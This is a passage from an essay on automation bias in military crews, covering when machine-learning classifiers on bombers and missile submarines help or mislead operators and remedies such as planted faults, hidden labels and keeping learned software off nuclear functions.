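Under the fourth principle, a use of AI is safer if mistakes have minor consequences, if civilian industry does something similar, and if people have time to review the output and a known truth to compare it with. It also helps if the rest of the system works without the AI and if something else can limit the damage when the AI fails.

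One argument for automation is that unaided people also make mistakes, as the students without the computer did in 1999. Auto GCAS has saved pilots who could not have saved themselves. Automation can also free up a crew's attention. TechCentral.ie's *US Air Force tests combat applications of AI* (2025) reports that AI helped operators in a four-day exercise choose targets faster and with less mental effort. However, faster decisions are not necessarily better, and the exercise simulated a conventional fight.

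Stanford engineers took a more cautious approach when they worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on an AI "copilot" for emergencies (Stanford University, 2026). It works like an advanced text search, quickly finding the information a pilot needs. The team tried it in a simulator and with test pilots in a Learjet. A pilot can read the passage it finds and decide whether it applies, which is much easier than checking an unexplained recommendation.

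Lin supports AI for maintenance and for planning before a conflict, so he would not object to most of this. The disagreement is about software that usually helps but whose rare failures are dangerous and hard to notice.

### A long sortie and a silent patrol

On a 37-hour bomber sortie, the autopilot does most of the flying so that the pilots can take turns sleeping. Without it, they would reach the target more tired and more likely to make mistakes. The case for automating this part of the flight is convincing because the work is routine, the crew can check the autopilot against other instruments, and either pilot can take over.

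Near the target, a machine-learning classifier might report a missile battery ahead. The crew may have less than a minute to turn, and flying closer to look could be fatal. If the navy analysts' result carries over to pilots, fatigue will also have made the crew worse at judging their own certainty. Lin's concerns apply strongly in this situation. The crew should treat the classifier's report as a warning to check against the other sensors, and should decide before take-off how much evidence would justify leaving the route.

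The crew of a missile submarine on patrol usually has more time, so an operator can replay a suspicious sound, ask a colleague to listen and wait for the contact to move. But the captain can't ask experts ashore without transmitting, and the crew may never find out whether a faint contact was a submarine. Without that feedback, operators don't learn how often their classifier is wrong, even after months at sea.

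Lin's six conditions lead to different conclusions about the two tools. The conclusions below are interpretations, because Lin does not apply his conditions to these cases.

| Condition for lower risk | Threat label on a bomber near its target | Sonar label on an SSBN |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | No | Not always: a needless manoeuvre could reveal the boat |
| Civilian industry does something similar | Hardly | Partly: civilian researchers classify ship noise |
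| People have time to review | Seconds or minutes | Often minutes or hours |
| The crew can learn the truth | Rarely in time | Rarely |
| The crew can work without it | Yes, if older warning equipment remains | Yes, if operators keep listening |
| Something else limits the damage | Other sensors and the second pilot | Other operators and further listening |

A classifier could still make the submarine's crew better at finding ordinary contacts and worse at finding the most important one. In another invented example, an attentive operator detects 70% of familiar submarines without software, and the software detects 95%. The operator then relaxes and notices only 20% of the submarines the software misses. Together they detect 96%.

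The software detects only 20% of submarines from a new, quieter class that was not in its training data. An attentive operator without the software would detect 50%, but one who has come to rely on it notices only 10% of those it misses. Together they detect 28%, so the boat would be safer without the software. If the operator stays attentive, together they detect 60%. The software is worth having in both cases only if the operator keeps listening when the software detects nothing.

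### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most obvious remedy is to show the crew the raw sensor data, but independent information alone is not enough. It did not prevent errors by the students in 1999, who had accurate gauges on the same screen as the faulty prompts, or by the airline pilots, who had five other signs of fire to check. People check less when checking takes effort, so designers should place the data next to the label rather than several menus away.

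A further step is to hide the software's label until the operator has made a judgement. This suits a submarine better than a bomber under attack. The cadets judged before seeing the label and caught most of the errors. The idea is promising but unproven, because no experiment here directly compared judging before and after seeing the label.

Stating how confident the software is can also help, if the crew knows how to use the information. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This supports telling trained people how reliable a system is, though the cadets received a description, not a percentage for each answer.

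A single reliability figure can mislead a crew when the software's reliability depends on conditions. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students identified ships through a simulated submarine periscope. Their automated adviser was right half the time overall, but it was always right in clear weather and always wrong in fog. A crew told only that it was "50% reliable" would ignore good advice in clear weather and accept too much bad advice in fog. As the title indicates, meaningful communication helped people adjust their trust, but superficially humanlike features did not.

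Because real faults are rare, crews can train with planted ones. If a classifier errs once in 200 contacts and an operator handles 20 contacts in a watch, the operator encounters one error every ten watches on average. One planted error per watch would keep the operator looking for mistakes and let the captain measure how many the crew catches. A precise measurement would take many watches, because a crew that catches 16 of 20 planted faults could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

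Airports already use this method, inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. No public trial appears to have tested it with bomber or SSBN crews. The nearest evidence comes from Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students. Students taught beforehand about errors of omission and commission followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.8 for those given normal training. The lesson did not reduce the number of events they missed when the computer gave no prompt. Telling students that they had to verify every prompt, or adding the word "Verify" to each one, made no significant difference. Planted faults should stay in simulators and recorded data, because a false contact on patrol could lead a crew to manoeuvre in response.

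In Skitka's experiment, 48 pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as 48 people who worked alone. But both members of a pair watched the same display and received the same prompts, and the second also had arithmetic problems to solve. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much a second crew member with separate sources of information would help.

If two people each independently catch 40% of the software's errors, together they catch 64%, which cuts a 5% error rate to 1.8%. If both start from the same false belief, as people did at Minot, and so miss the same errors, the rate falls only to 3%, the same as with one person checking. On a B-21, one pilot could look at the fused sensor picture while the other checked individual sensors, but an F-35A carries only one pilot.

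*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that fighter pilots' trust in one component of a system can affect their trust in the whole system, which is another reason to keep sources distinct. A classifier that raises many false alarms might therefore lead a crew to doubt a good navigation system, or a good autopilot might lead it to put more trust in a poor classifier.

Keeping learned software off nuclear functions is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on an alert crew, and the US Air Force's rules already largely require it. The evidence for it comes from engineering rather than from experiments with people. Inspectors can check that the software isn't connected to nuclear functions, but they can only estimate how attentive a crew is. The separation also meets Lin's condition that the rest of the system should work without the AI.

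A classifier with no connection to the weapon can still mislead the crew through its display. Commanders can reduce this risk by requiring a second source before a report from machine-learning software changes the mission.
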